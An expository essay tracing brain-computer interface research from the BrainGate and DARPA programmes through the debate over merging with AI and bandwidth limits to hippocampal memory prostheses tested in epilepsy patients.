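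Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology decoded the goal of a movement instead of its path. In *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics* (Musallam and colleagues, 2004), three monkeys received 64 electrodes in one planning area of the parietal cortex and 32 in another, and one of them received 64 more in the premotor cortex. A target flashed briefly, and the monkey had to keep still and remember its location. The software predicted the target from 900 milliseconds of brain activity during the wait. If the prediction was correct, a cursor jumped to the target and the monkey received a reward.

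With eight parietal neurons, the software picked the right target out of four in 64.4% of 250 trials, where guessing would give 25%. With 16 premotor neurons it managed 67.5% among eight targets, where guessing would give 12.5%. The scores look alike, but the second carries more information. For *N* equally likely targets, accuracy *P* and errors spread evenly over the wrong targets, the information in each choice is

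log₂*N* + *P* log₂*P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1)].

This gives about 0.5 bits per choice with four targets and 1.2 bits with eight. A person using a mouse could choose almost perfectly, which would give nearly 2 bits with four targets and nearly 3 with eight.

The same neurons also carried information about what reward the monkey expected. In a later analysis of the recordings, Musallam and colleagues could tell preferred from less preferred rewards with about 85% accuracy. Caltech's *Neuroscientists Demonstrate New Way to Control Prosthetic Device with Brain Signals* presents this as a way to monitor a paralysed patient's preferences and moods continuously. An implant fitted to move a cursor could therefore also reveal things its user had not chosen to communicate.

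### The first BrainGate participant

Donoghue and his colleagues had founded a company, Cyberkinetics, in 2001 to turn the research into a treatment. The first participant received its BrainGate system in June 2004. Known as MN, he was a 25-year-old man who had been unable to move his arms or legs since a knife severed his spinal cord three years earlier. *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia* (Hochberg, Serruya and colleagues, 2006) reported on 57 sessions over nine months.

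The hand area of MN's motor cortex still produced usable signals after three years without a working hand, which nobody could be sure of beforehand. The array's 96 recording electrodes, each a millimetre long, picked up about 27 distinguishable signals a day, though the number ranged from 3 to 57. Some neurons fired faster when he imagined closing his hand, and others responded to imagined movements of the wrist or elbow.

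To train the decoder, a technician moved a cursor with a mouse and MN imagined following it with his hand. In the main test he had to move his own cursor from the centre of the screen to one of four targets and hold it there. Over six sessions he hit between 73% and 95% of them, against 6.5% in a control comparison. His successful attempts took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with about 1.1 seconds for able-bodied people using a mouse. The cursor wobbled and was hard to hold still.

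MN could also open simulated email and adjust a television while talking. He could open and close a prosthetic hand and make a robot arm perform simple actions. He could not use the system alone, because a technician had to set it up, and a cable ran from a metal connector on his skull to a cart of equipment.

After six and a half months the number of signals fell. When the researchers later tested the electrodes, 54 seemed to have short-circuited, which suggests a hardware fault rather than scarring in the brain. A second participant, aged 55, also abruptly lost signal at 11 months. These failures support the Duke group's warning about depending on a few channels, although extra electrodes would not help if they all shared a faulty connector.

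### What DARPA paid for

DARPA returned to neurotechnology in 1999 with a programme called Fundamental Research at the BIO:INFO:MICRO Interface, which brought together biologists, computer scientists and makers of tiny devices. According to Codon, it funded the work behind all three monkey studies. The Brown experiments also received support from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and those at Duke from the National Science Foundation and a private foundation. NIH had funded research on neural prostheses, including better speech processing for cochlear implants, since the 1970s.

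In 2001 DARPA expanded the effort into its Brain Machine Interfaces programme. Defense Media Network describes the programme's task as recording neural activity in animals and decoding the states that go with memory, perception and the intention to move. DARPA wanted to do more than restore movement, and a reposted copy of its *Brain Machine Interfaces* gives the goal as "augmenting human performance" by reading codes in the brain non-invasively and in real time. But the programme's best-known results came from electrodes inside the cortex, which restricted the technology to people with a medical reason for surgery.

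Human Assisted Neural Devices (HAND) followed around 2004. McCarty and Cvitkovic, in Codon, estimate its funding at $150 million or more and think it was DARPA's largest neurotechnology programme. They put many of the agency's brain projects between $50 million and $100 million, but give no budgets for the programmes of 1999 and 2001. DARPA's *Direct Brain Machine Interface* (2004) describes HAND as using brain activity to command and communicate with the world through prosthetics and "peripheral devices", a term that could cover an artificial arm or a weapon's controls. That aim is broader than helping amputees, which is what HAND is usually remembered for.

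Revolutionizing Prosthetics, which began in 2006 and reportedly cost about $100 million, had the narrower aim of building an artificial arm that a person could use for ordinary daily tasks. Neurotech Reports lists a requirement that the user could wear it for 18 hours a day without discomfort or skin damage. The design also had to carry commands to the arm and sensations back to the user. Geoffrey Ling, the programme's manager, said that HAND had recently decoded movement well enough for a robot arm to run "entirely by direct brain control". That work was done with monkeys in a laboratory, and the human evidence in 2006 was limited to MN's few simple actions.

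### Augmented Cognition

DARPA also looked for ways to help healthy operators without surgery. Its Augmented Cognition programme, which ran from about 2001 to 2006, revived the idea behind Donchin's earlier work on mental workload. Sensors would estimate how busy a person was from EEG, heart rate, pupil size and other signs, and a computer would adapt the display. If a soldier seemed overloaded, the system might hold back routine messages, switch a warning from text to sound, or take over a minor task.

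DARPA's Augmented Cognition program depended on measuring mental load reliably. St. John and colleagues' *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment* (2004) describes tests of 20 measures, supplied by several research groups, on people doing a simulated naval task. Eleven detected changes in mental activity as the task became harder or easier. This was an advance because the sensors worked in near real time, but detecting a change in a controlled simulation is easier than judging the state of a tired soldier on the move.

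The contractors later reported large improvements on particular simulated tasks when the displays adapted. Such gains depend heavily on how bad the unadapted display was. A system that holds back messages can also make a serious mistake if it misjudges which ones matter, and the user may not know that anything is missing. Augmented Cognition tried to help people make better use of the attention they already had, but it did not give them more attention or a new channel for commands from the brain.

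### Why injured veterans gave defence and medicine a shared aim

DARPA was already funding brain interfaces in 1999, before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and augmenting performance was among its early aims. Scientific American's *Pentagon Gambles on Brain Implants, Bionic Limbs and Combat Exoskeletons* is therefore only partly right to attribute the agency's investment in neuroscience and brain interfaces to those wars and the wish to help injured veterans. The wars do help explain the size of the later prosthetics programmes and their focus on arms. Body armour and faster evacuation were saving soldiers who would have died in earlier wars, and many came home without a limb.

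Working with injured veterans helped both medicine and defence. Researchers could justify brain surgery on a person who might regain an ability, but an ethics committee would have been very unlikely to approve it for a healthy pilot. DARPA could help people to whom the country owed something while developing methods of reading movement from the brain that might later serve other purposes. Hospitals and universities received funding for work on conditions that affect too few people to attract much investment. The commercial case was weak enough that Cyberkinetics ran short of funds, and academic researchers took over the BrainGate work in 2009.

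The medical and military aims overlapped less than the publicity suggested. Most amputees do not need a brain implant, because muscles and nerves in the remaining part of the limb can still send commands to a prosthesis. People with severe spinal injuries, strokes or ALS have the most to gain from an implant, and most of them are civilians, as MN was. McCarty and Cvitkovic conclude that by 2023 more than a billion dollars of DARPA neurotechnology grants had produced almost nothing in wide use among soldiers or veterans.

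This record partly supports the merger argument's fourth claim, that medical and military demand will pay for the technology. That demand funded the discovery that a paralysed person can move a cursor using signals from the cortex, but it did not produce a device that many patients could buy, let alone one for healthy people.

### Two reports on going past repair

Medicine and defence shared the aim of restoring lost function, which left open whether anyone should use the same methods on healthy people. In June 2002, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which came out of a workshop sponsored by their agency and the US Department of Commerce. They argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging into a single field, and that the government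 should make human performance a national research priority. They hoped to see fast, direct links between brains and machines within 10 to 20 years, among other benefits, and thought these links would change factory work, driving, warfare, sport and art.

Roco and Bainbridge treated repair and improvement as parts of one programme. In their view, a better memory or a faster link to a machine would make workers more productive and the country safer, whether or not the user had been ill. They had little evidence for their timetable. In 2002, the strongest evidence for a direct link between brain and machine was a monkey moving a cursor with signals from a few dozen neurons at most, and 20 years later healthy people still had no such device.

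The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body chaired by the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, was much more cautious in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). The council wrote mainly about drugs, genetic selection and ageing, but its argument applies equally to implants. It started from the distinction between therapy and enhancement but doubted that this distinction could settle moral questions, because nobody can say exactly where normal memory or mood ends.

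The council worried about safety, unfair advantage and pressure to conform, but it thought enhancement would be a problem even if it were safe, equally available and freely chosen. People value an achievement partly because someone practised for it, understood what they were doing and did it themselves. A runner who wins because of a drug may have less claim to the performance. An enthusiast can reply that people already use coffee, spectacles and good coaching without feeling that their work belongs to someone else. The council's answer was that training works through a person's own effort and experience, whereas a drug can change the result without involving either. That contrast is weaker for a brain interface like MN's, because he controlled it by intending to move and got better at using it with practice.

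There is less disagreement when the result matters more than who deserves credit for it. The council allowed that a society might accept stimulants for fighter pilots but not for students, or hand-steadying drugs for surgeons but not for musicians. A surgical patient wants a steady hand and does not care whether the surgeon earned it. But this exception covers much of what a defence agency would want to do, and it does not protect the soldier's own interests, which would need separate safeguards.

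*DARPA-funded efforts in the development of novel brain-computer interface technologies*, a later review by authors from the agency, divides DARPA's programmes into those that restore lost function and those that improve training and performance, and describes the two as complementary. After 2009 the agency funded both memory implants for patients and wearable interfaces for able-bodied troops.

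## The case for merging with AI and the dispute over bandwidth, from 1993

Roco and Bainbridge wanted to link brains to machines so that people would work better. The more drastic argument that people would need such links to keep up with AI was already nine years old by 2002. Supporters of this argument for merging with AI later relied mostly on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a brain and a computer.

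### Vinge's second road to superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) started from Good's intelligence explosion and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would stop working at that point. He also thought laws against it would fail, because any country or company that gave up the advantage would leave it to someone else.

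Vinge saw other routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI. A computer network and its users might together become superhumanly intelligent, or an interface might become so intimate that its user counted as superhuman. He called this approach intelligence amplification (IA) and thought it was probably much easier than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems, so engineers could build on the human brain without first understanding it. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

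Most of the projects Vinge recommended needed no surgery. They included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving answers. He was more cautious about direct links to the brain. A link of 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke, and the electrodes might not need precise targets because the brain could learn to use them. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require exact knowledge of how vision works and a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast path separate from the existing senses would be harder still. Vinge suspected that the electrodes would have to be present while the brain was forming, and suggested experiments on animal embryos.

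Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be the safer approach, but he couldn't conclude that it was. One of his reviewers warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one. He concluded only that IA might give people more options.

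His comparison of the two approaches has held up poorly for implants. Thirty years later, software could write essays and computer programs, while the best implants were restoring some of the abilities paralysed people had lost.

### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the most detailed timetable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He extrapolated from the price of computing, which had fallen exponentially for decades. He expected the link to the brain to come from nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream and communicate with neurons from inside the brain's capillaries.

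In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his 2045 date for the singularity. According to *We Are the Borg*, science writer Sam Kean's review in The American Scholar, Kurzweil expects people to overcome the technical obstacles and their own reluctance by the late 2030s. He predicts that by then "our thinking itself will be largely nonbiological."

In this kind of merger, the brain and the machine share the processing, and the machine's share keeps growing. Suppose the artificial part starts with 1% of a person's thinking capacity and doubles every year, while the biological part stays the same. The artificial part would pass half of the total in the seventh year and 99% in the fourteenth. The biological brain would still have all its original capacity, but that would be less than 1% of the total.

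The price of computing is a poor guide to when anyone will invent the nanobots, and a date in the late 2030s leaves barely a decade to develop them, test them and persuade healthy people to accept them. Kean also doubts that brains and computers could work together so closely. He cites an example from Kurzweil's own book, IBM's program Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Given a clue about an elected body with 736 members, Watson correctly named the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Kurzweil accepts that Watson reached its answers in a way alien to human thought, and Kean asks whether joining two such different systems would produce only a jumble.

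A person can still use a separate machine despite that difference, because the machine can put its finished answer into words. But in shared processing, the brain would have to use the machine's half-finished work, including guesses like Watson's third.

### Musk, Urban and Altman

Elon Musk brought the argument to a much larger audience. At a conference in California in June 2016, he said that even a benign superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like its house cats. He proposed adding a digital layer to the brain, above the cortex, to prevent this. He co-founded Neuralink that year. In Dubai in February 2017, he said the obstacle was the speed of the connection between brain and computer, especially for output. He said a computer could communicate at a trillion bits per second, and a person typing on a phone at about 10.

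An article in The Conversation replied the following week that the human part of such a system might not stay useful. People could at first supply judgements that software makes badly, but the software would keep improving and the brain would not. The article also described an airport guard whose implant checks thousands of faces. Image-recognition software can mistake a person for a bicycle after a change of less than 1% in the picture, so a criminal who knew this could use it to get past the guard.

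In April 2017 Tim Urban published the fullest account of Musk's reasoning, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, on his blog Wait But Why. Urban starts with the history of communication. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and writing and printing preserved that knowledge and spread it further. He also notes that the number of possible conversations grows quickly with the size of a group. Among *n* people, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible conversations between two or more of them, which is 26 for five people and more than a million for twenty. He presents a faster link between minds and machines as the next step in this history.

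Urban describes the brain as a limbic system, which handles emotion and drives, with a cortex above it that reasons and plans. Musk thinks phones and computers already form a third layer, so people are already cyborgs. According to a line reproduced on organism.earth's *Tim Urban*, a cyborg's capabilities matter regardless of which side of the skull they come from. But people have to give the third layer instructions with two slow thumbs. With a fast enough connection, AI could become a part of the self that works with the cortex as the cortex works with the limbic system. Musk told Urban that healthy people might be using such a device in eight to ten years, which would be between 2025 and 2027.

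niplav objects to the comparison because the limbic system is not a more intelligent agent with goals of its own, which an advanced AI might be. The cortex and the limbic system also developed together in a single body that lives or dies as a whole, so their cooperation is weak evidence about a brain and a company's software.

Sam Altman, who co-founded the AI company OpenAI with Musk and others, made a different case for merging in his blog post *The Merge* (December 2017). He thought the merger had already begun, because phones directed what people did and social media determined how they felt. He thought it could continue through electrodes or just through close friendship with a chatbot. He called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better for people and AI to be on one team.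 Altman later co-founded the brain-interface company Merge Labs.

Musk's version of the argument depends on a faster connection, while Altman's depends on common interests. A faster connection would not guarantee common interests, just as two people can talk all day and still want different things. Altman's examples suggest that a close connection can itself be a danger, since people are already closely connected to phones that control what they do next.

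### Bostrom's objections

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, had answered much of this three years earlier in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He doubted that implants would produce superintelligence and gave four main reasons.

**Surgery is risky.** Electrodes can cause infection or bleeding, or move out of place. Bostrom gave deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease as his example of a very successful implant, but he cited a study in which treated patients had poorer verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory than a comparison group. Better surgery could weaken this objection, but it would not affect the other three.

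**The senses already carry a lot of information to the brain.** By the estimate Bostrom used, the retina sends it nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. People can already use the internet without a brain implant. For output, an implant that picked up inner speech would do roughly the same job as a microphone with speech-recognition software. A machine outside the body is also easier to upgrade than an implant.

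**The brain's own processing limits how fast people think and learn.** Extra data would not speed up either one without an upgrade to the neural machinery that makes sense of it, which includes most of the brain. An implant that replaced all of that machinery would amount to an artificial intelligence, and there would be no particular reason to put it inside a skull.

**Each brain has its own code.** Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats. The neurons that represent a concept in one person's brain depend on that person's experiences, genes and luck, so nobody can copy a pattern of firing into another brain and expect it to mean the same thing. Language translates thoughts into symbols both people know. A device that skipped language would have to translate between the two brains' codes in real time, and Bostrom thought building it would probably be as hard as building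 human-level AI.

He left open the possibility that the brain might gradually learn to use a device, much as an infant's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes, in which case the implant itself would not need to understand anything. Cochlear implants give this idea some support, since their users often improve with practice. But cochlear implants build on the cochlea's known map of pitch, and an implant that delivered facts or plans would have no comparable map to build on.

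### How many bits per second a person produces

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, tested the idea of a bandwidth problem by collecting measurements of human speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimated that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second.

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If option *i* has probability *p*(*i*), the average information in a choice, called its entropy, is

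*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*).

Four equally likely options give 2 bits of entropy. If one option is almost certain, the entropy is close to zero, because an observer could almost always guess the choice.

Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to a task. For a typist, hitting a different key matters, but holding it down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not. An expert typist produces about 120 words a minute, which is 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that makes 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, a figure from experiments by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The typist's rate is therefore

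2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

Speech at 160 words a minute gives about 13 bits per second on the same assumptions. Typing on a phone at 40 words a minute gives about 3, so dictating would already be four times faster. T15, who averaged 56 words a minute with his speech implant, produced nearly 5.

Estimates of how fast people can output information depend heavily on how predictable that output is assumed to be. If a typist chose at random among 26 letters and a space, each character would carry 4.75 bits, and 10 characters a second would give almost 48 bits per second. That overstates the typist's real rate, because expert typists slow down sharply when copying random characters. Estimates for speech also depend on how researchers treat predictability. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39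 bits per second when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words. The higher figure includes much of the redundancy that lets a listener guess the next sound.

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that have little to do with language:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
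| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Speaking English | 160 words a minute, 1 bit per character | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | One of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | Half a second for each decision | 30–50 |

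The cube is the most useful case for judging an implant, because it separates perception from movement. Tommy Cherry, the American teenager who set the record, spent about 5.5 of his 12.78 seconds looking at the cube and the rest turning it, so the two stages took about the same time. If slow hands had been the main obstacle, looking should have taken much less time than turning.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough, because the rates in the table differ by a factor of ten and some of the calculations are questionable. For the video game Tetris, the preprint gives about 7 bits per second, but its own assumptions of 36 equally likely placements and three or four pieces a second would give 16 to 21. Even with such corrections, human performance would still be far slower than a computer.

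The senses receive far more information. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye could transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Circuits in the retina compress the signal before it leaves the eye. If each of the million fibres in the optic nerve fired 50 times a second, with 2 bits per spike, together they would carry 100 million bits per second. *The restless brain* gives much lower figures: about a million bits per second leave the retina and 10,000 reach the input layer of the primary visual cortex, while conscious awareness handles 100 or less.

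Zheng and Meister divide a billion bits of sensory input by 10 bits of behaviour and get a ratio of 100 million, which they consider perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. But the ratio compares unlike things. The billion is the full capacity of the receptors, including predictable and irrelevant input, while the 10 counts only what affects a task. A security camera with an output of one billion bits and a guard who reports "nobody there" would show a similar gap. The ratio does show that the senses take in plenty of data.

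### What a tenfold faster channel would change

Suppose an implant raised the maximum output from 10 bits per second to 100. A person writing a 500-word memo has about 2,500 characters to enter, which takes just over four minutes at expert typing speed. If they also spend 56 minutes deciding what to write, the whole job takes an hour. The implant would cut the typing to 25 seconds and the whole job to about 56 and a half minutes, about 6% less.

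By the same arithmetic as for Licklider's working hours, if output takes up a fraction *f* of the job, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.9*f*).

A tenfold faster output channel makes a job about 1.8 times faster if output accounts for half of the job's time, and about 5.3 times faster if it accounts for nine-tenths. The same implant can therefore be worth much more to a patient. With the head-controlled mouse that T15 could use at 6 words a minute, entering the memo would take 83 minutes, and a tenfold faster channel would cut the whole job from 139 minutes to 64.

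The result is similar when a healthy person asks an AI system a question. Saying a 30-word request takes about 11 seconds. A 600-word answer has 3,000 characters and takes 100 seconds to read at 30 characters a second. An output channel ten times faster would save 10 seconds out of 111. Output also matters less as software gets better at predicting what its user wants, because the user then needs only a few words.

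These calculations favor the implant because they assume that the user has 100 bits per second to send. If people can only choose what to say or do at something like 10 bits per second, most of the implant's capacity would go unused. Zheng and Meister quote Musk's complaint from 2018: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." They predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and that he could use a telephone instead. Musk had given the same figure for a person typing on a phone, but he attributed it to slow thumbs, while Zheng and Meister attribute it to the speed of thought.

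A faster channel would do little to narrow the gap between people and computers. By Musk's figures, a computer communicates 100 billion times faster than a person, so it would still be 10 billion times faster if people sped up tenfold. niplav adds that an implant multiplies human speed by a fixed amount, while AI systems keep improving. If AI speed doubled every year, it would cancel out a tenfold human gain in a little over three years.

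More output would help considerably with some tasks. A device that reads direction, speed and grip can control a robot hand well, unlike one that recognises only "left", "right" and "click". Delays also matter to someone who has to make many small corrections. These are good reasons to build faster implants for people who cannot move, but a healthy person already has a fast connection to their own hands.

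People also seem to do their deliberate thinking one item at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters examine possible lines of play one after another, though examining them all at once would give them an enormous advantage. A guest at a noisy party follows one conversation and loses the rest, so each of Urban's twenty people could follow only one of the million conversations that may be possible among them.

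### Replies to the estimate of 10 bits per second

Some critics think that Zheng and Meister left out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be "vastly higher" if they had included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. But he found their case for conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight". His objection would matter in designing an artificial leg, but it does less to help the merger argument, which depends on people making decisions faster.

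Matt Angle runs Paradromics, a company that makes high-data-rate implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, largely accepts that decisions are slow. He calculates that the body's movements contain much more information. With 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each and 10 measurements a second, describing a person's posture takes

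14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This estimate assumes that every joint can jump to any position ten times a second, which is like assuming that a typist chooses letters at random. Real joints move smoothly and together, so a good prediction of the next posture would greatly reduce the number.

Angle makes a better point about recording. An implant may have to record a great deal of neural activity to recover one slow stream of decisions, just as a police camera needs a detailed picture to read a plate number that takes up only a few bytes. So even if Zheng and Meister are right about the output, engineers still have good reason to add electrodes.

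In his other reply, about experience, he imagines a fairground game in which a player shoots a basketball to the left when a screen shows a cat and to the right when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision, which a paralysed player could make through a simple implant while a robot took the shot. The player would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. A blind person who wants to see their children's faces may likewise not be satisfied with a spoken description, though Zheng and Meister think narration would often be the more practical aid. Angle has a strong case for restoring sight and movement in detail, but it doesn't imply that healthy people would think faster with the same equipment.

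Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that people often lump together as "bandwidth": how much neural activity a device can record or stimulate, how much information a decoder can extract from that activity, and how much the user means to communicate. Adding electrodes directly increases only the first. Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, expects large early gains as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, followed by diminishing returns.

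One reason is that the user has to approve what the implant sends. A person may prepare a word and then reject it, or start planning a movement and then cancel it. A faster implant would pick up more of these tentative words and movements, but the user would still have to decide which ones to send. A decoder that predicts the user's next words can save time, as the suggestions on a phone do, but the user still has to read and accept them. A device that skipped this step could transmit much more, but some of what it sent would not be the user's own.

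Jiang also points out that human measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools. A faster stream of plans or ideas might exist inside the brain without reaching the hands or voice. Nobody has measured one, and Jiang doubts it could be many times faster than behaviour, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed. Brain rhythms have similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, which fits that view but does not prove it.

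### What words might fail to carry

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, writing on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book, apply their point about screens to output as well. They write that keyboards, mice, joysticks and steering wheels are hard to beat, so a simple data link would add little. They also compare augmented humans to cyborg horses. Someone in 1908 could in principle have tried to build a horse that outran a Model T, but cars would have arrived first even if the work on horses had begun twenty years earlier. The comparison assumes that brains are about as hard to improve as horses, which is the point in dispute, but it does show that an implant has to be ready in time as well as work.

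The best answer to the point about screens and keyboards is that these devices carry only what a person has already turned into words or movements. Musk told Urban that ideas lose something when speakers compress them into speech and listeners unpack them. Two people with implants might exchange the idea itself. The gain could be large. A picture of 100 by 100 black or white squares can contain up to 10,000 bits, so an architect would need about 17 minutes to convey it at 10 bits per second. If the picture already existed in the architect's brain in that much detail, an implant might send it in a moment.

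Zheng and Meister doubt that people have such detailed pictures in their minds to send. They call the feeling that inner life is much richer than speech "the Musk illusion". A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all at once. Similarly, a scene seems sharp everywhere because people can look at any part of it, but dinner guests who close their eyes find it hard to describe the table. In 1970 researchers reported that one woman could memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots well enough to combine it, on another day, with a second pattern shown to her other eye. This would have required roughly 100 bits per second, and no later reports have supported the claim.

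Their evidence does not fully support the word "illusion", because they measured behaviour and could not have detected thoughts that never affect it. They also suspect that experiments on the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, have used tasks too simple to reveal how much goes on there. The idea that the brain holds rich content that words cannot convey is therefore untested, and a direct link would offer healthy people much more than a telephone does only if that idea were true.

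Angle suggests looking for this content between the brain areas that handle raw sensation and those that make decisions. There, the brain may represent a scene in a compact form that still feels detailed. An implant that wrote to such an area might create a vivid experience with far less data than the eye sends. The hypothesis is reasonable, but he does not name an area where anyone has done this.

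Some evidence suggests that machines can read meaning from the brain as well as movement. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or silently telling themselves. Each volunteer first spent about 16 hours in the scanner to train the decoder on their brain's responses to language. A decoder trained on other people's brains did barely better than chance. Bostrom was right that each brain's code is partly its own, but software can apparently learn some of it with enough data from that person. The output was still a paraphrase in words, which the volunteers could have spoken faster, and the scanner could not send anything back to the brain.

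Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if scientists began to work out how brains represent ideas, AI researchers might be the first to benefit, because even a partial understanding could give them ideas for better software. They would not have to wait for surgeons, clinical trials or volunteers.

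## Military programmes for memory, training and healthy soldiers, from 2009

DARPA was funding devices that could test parts of the merger argument while Musk and his critics argued about bandwidth. Some were memory implants, which researchers could try only in patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Others were meant to help healthy troops learn faster or control machines through a headset.

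### A bridge across the hippocampus

The hippocampus, deep in each side of the brain, helps form new memories of events. Signals pass through it from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California (USC), wanted to replace that connection in people who had lost it. His device would record the firing in CA3, calculate how CA1 would normally respond, and stimulate CA1 with the result.

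Berger's device receives its input and delivers its output inside the brain, whereas a cochlear implant takes its input from the outside world and a robot arm delivers its output there. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains that the device has to turn one region's signals into another's. This makes it the nearest thing to a first step in gradually replacing the brain.

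In 2009 DARPA began funding the work through the REMIND (Restorative Encoding Memory Integration Neural Device) programme. About $15 million went to USC and Wake Forest University, according to Codon.

The device depends on a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model, which predicts when each CA1 neuron should fire. The review *Memory Prosthesis* lists its components. In simplified form, the model calculates for each neuron

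*w*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*).

Here *u* is the combined effect of recent spikes in the recorded CA3 neurons, *a* is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own last spikes, and *ε* is random noise. When *w* rises above a threshold, the model predicts a spike and the stimulator delivers a pulse. The researchers fit *u* and *a* to recordings from an animal doing a memory task. The model is nonlinear, so two CA3 spikes close together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

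In the rat version of the task, rats had to remember a choice during a delay and then pick the opposite one. After the researchers chemically damaged the CA3–CA1 connection, rats succeeded less than half the time without the device and more than 90% of the time with it.

The group also stimulated rats with patterns recorded from other rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, this helped recipients to hold information over delays they had not practised. Geoffrey Ling of DARPA claimed more than this experiment supports when he said in 2015 that a recipient rat could perform within seconds a task that normally took eight weeks to learn. The result counts only slightly against Bostrom's objection that every brain has its own code, because a task with two possible answers needs very little code.

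### Trials in people with epilepsy

Berger told Codon that the DARPA money ran out after about six years, before any human trial. Musk's secretary then called, and the two men met before Musk launched Neuralink in July 2016. The meeting was planned for half an hour but lasted three hours. Musk later gave $1 million for human trials and then for a prosthesis that could improve memory in healthy adults.

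Musk's gift was about a fifteenth of what DARPA had spent on REMIND. DARPA also supported the research in humans through a second programme, Restoring Active Memory (RAM). RAM began in 2014 or 2015 and added teams at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) credits DARPA and does not mention Musk, so it is unclear how much his money contributed to the results.

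Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, studied eight volunteers with epilepsy whose doctors had temporarily implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Some of these electrodes could record single neurons in the hippocampus. Each patient saw an image, waited briefly and then picked it out from four or five. The team first recorded neurons during this task and fitted a model to each patient. They later stimulated CA1, a part of the hippocampus, in the patterns the model predicted while the patient looked at a new image.

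Performance on the task improved by 37%. In a second test, patients tried to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their performance by 35%. These gains are relative, so someone who would otherwise recognise 50 photographs out of 100 would recognise 67 or 68 with stimulation.

The patients still had a working CA3–CA1 connection, however damaged, so the device reinforced existing activity rather than bridging a gap as it had in rats. The doctors removed the electrodes once they had located the seizures, typically after about two weeks, and nobody learned whether the benefit would last for months.

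Later trials produced smaller and less consistent gains. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 25 patients from the same pool as the 2018 study. Among the 11 with no history of head injury, the share of correct answers rose from about 71% without stimulation to 81% with it, a relative gain of 15%. These figures exclude pictures of buildings, because some of the stimulation patterns had made patients worse at remembering them.

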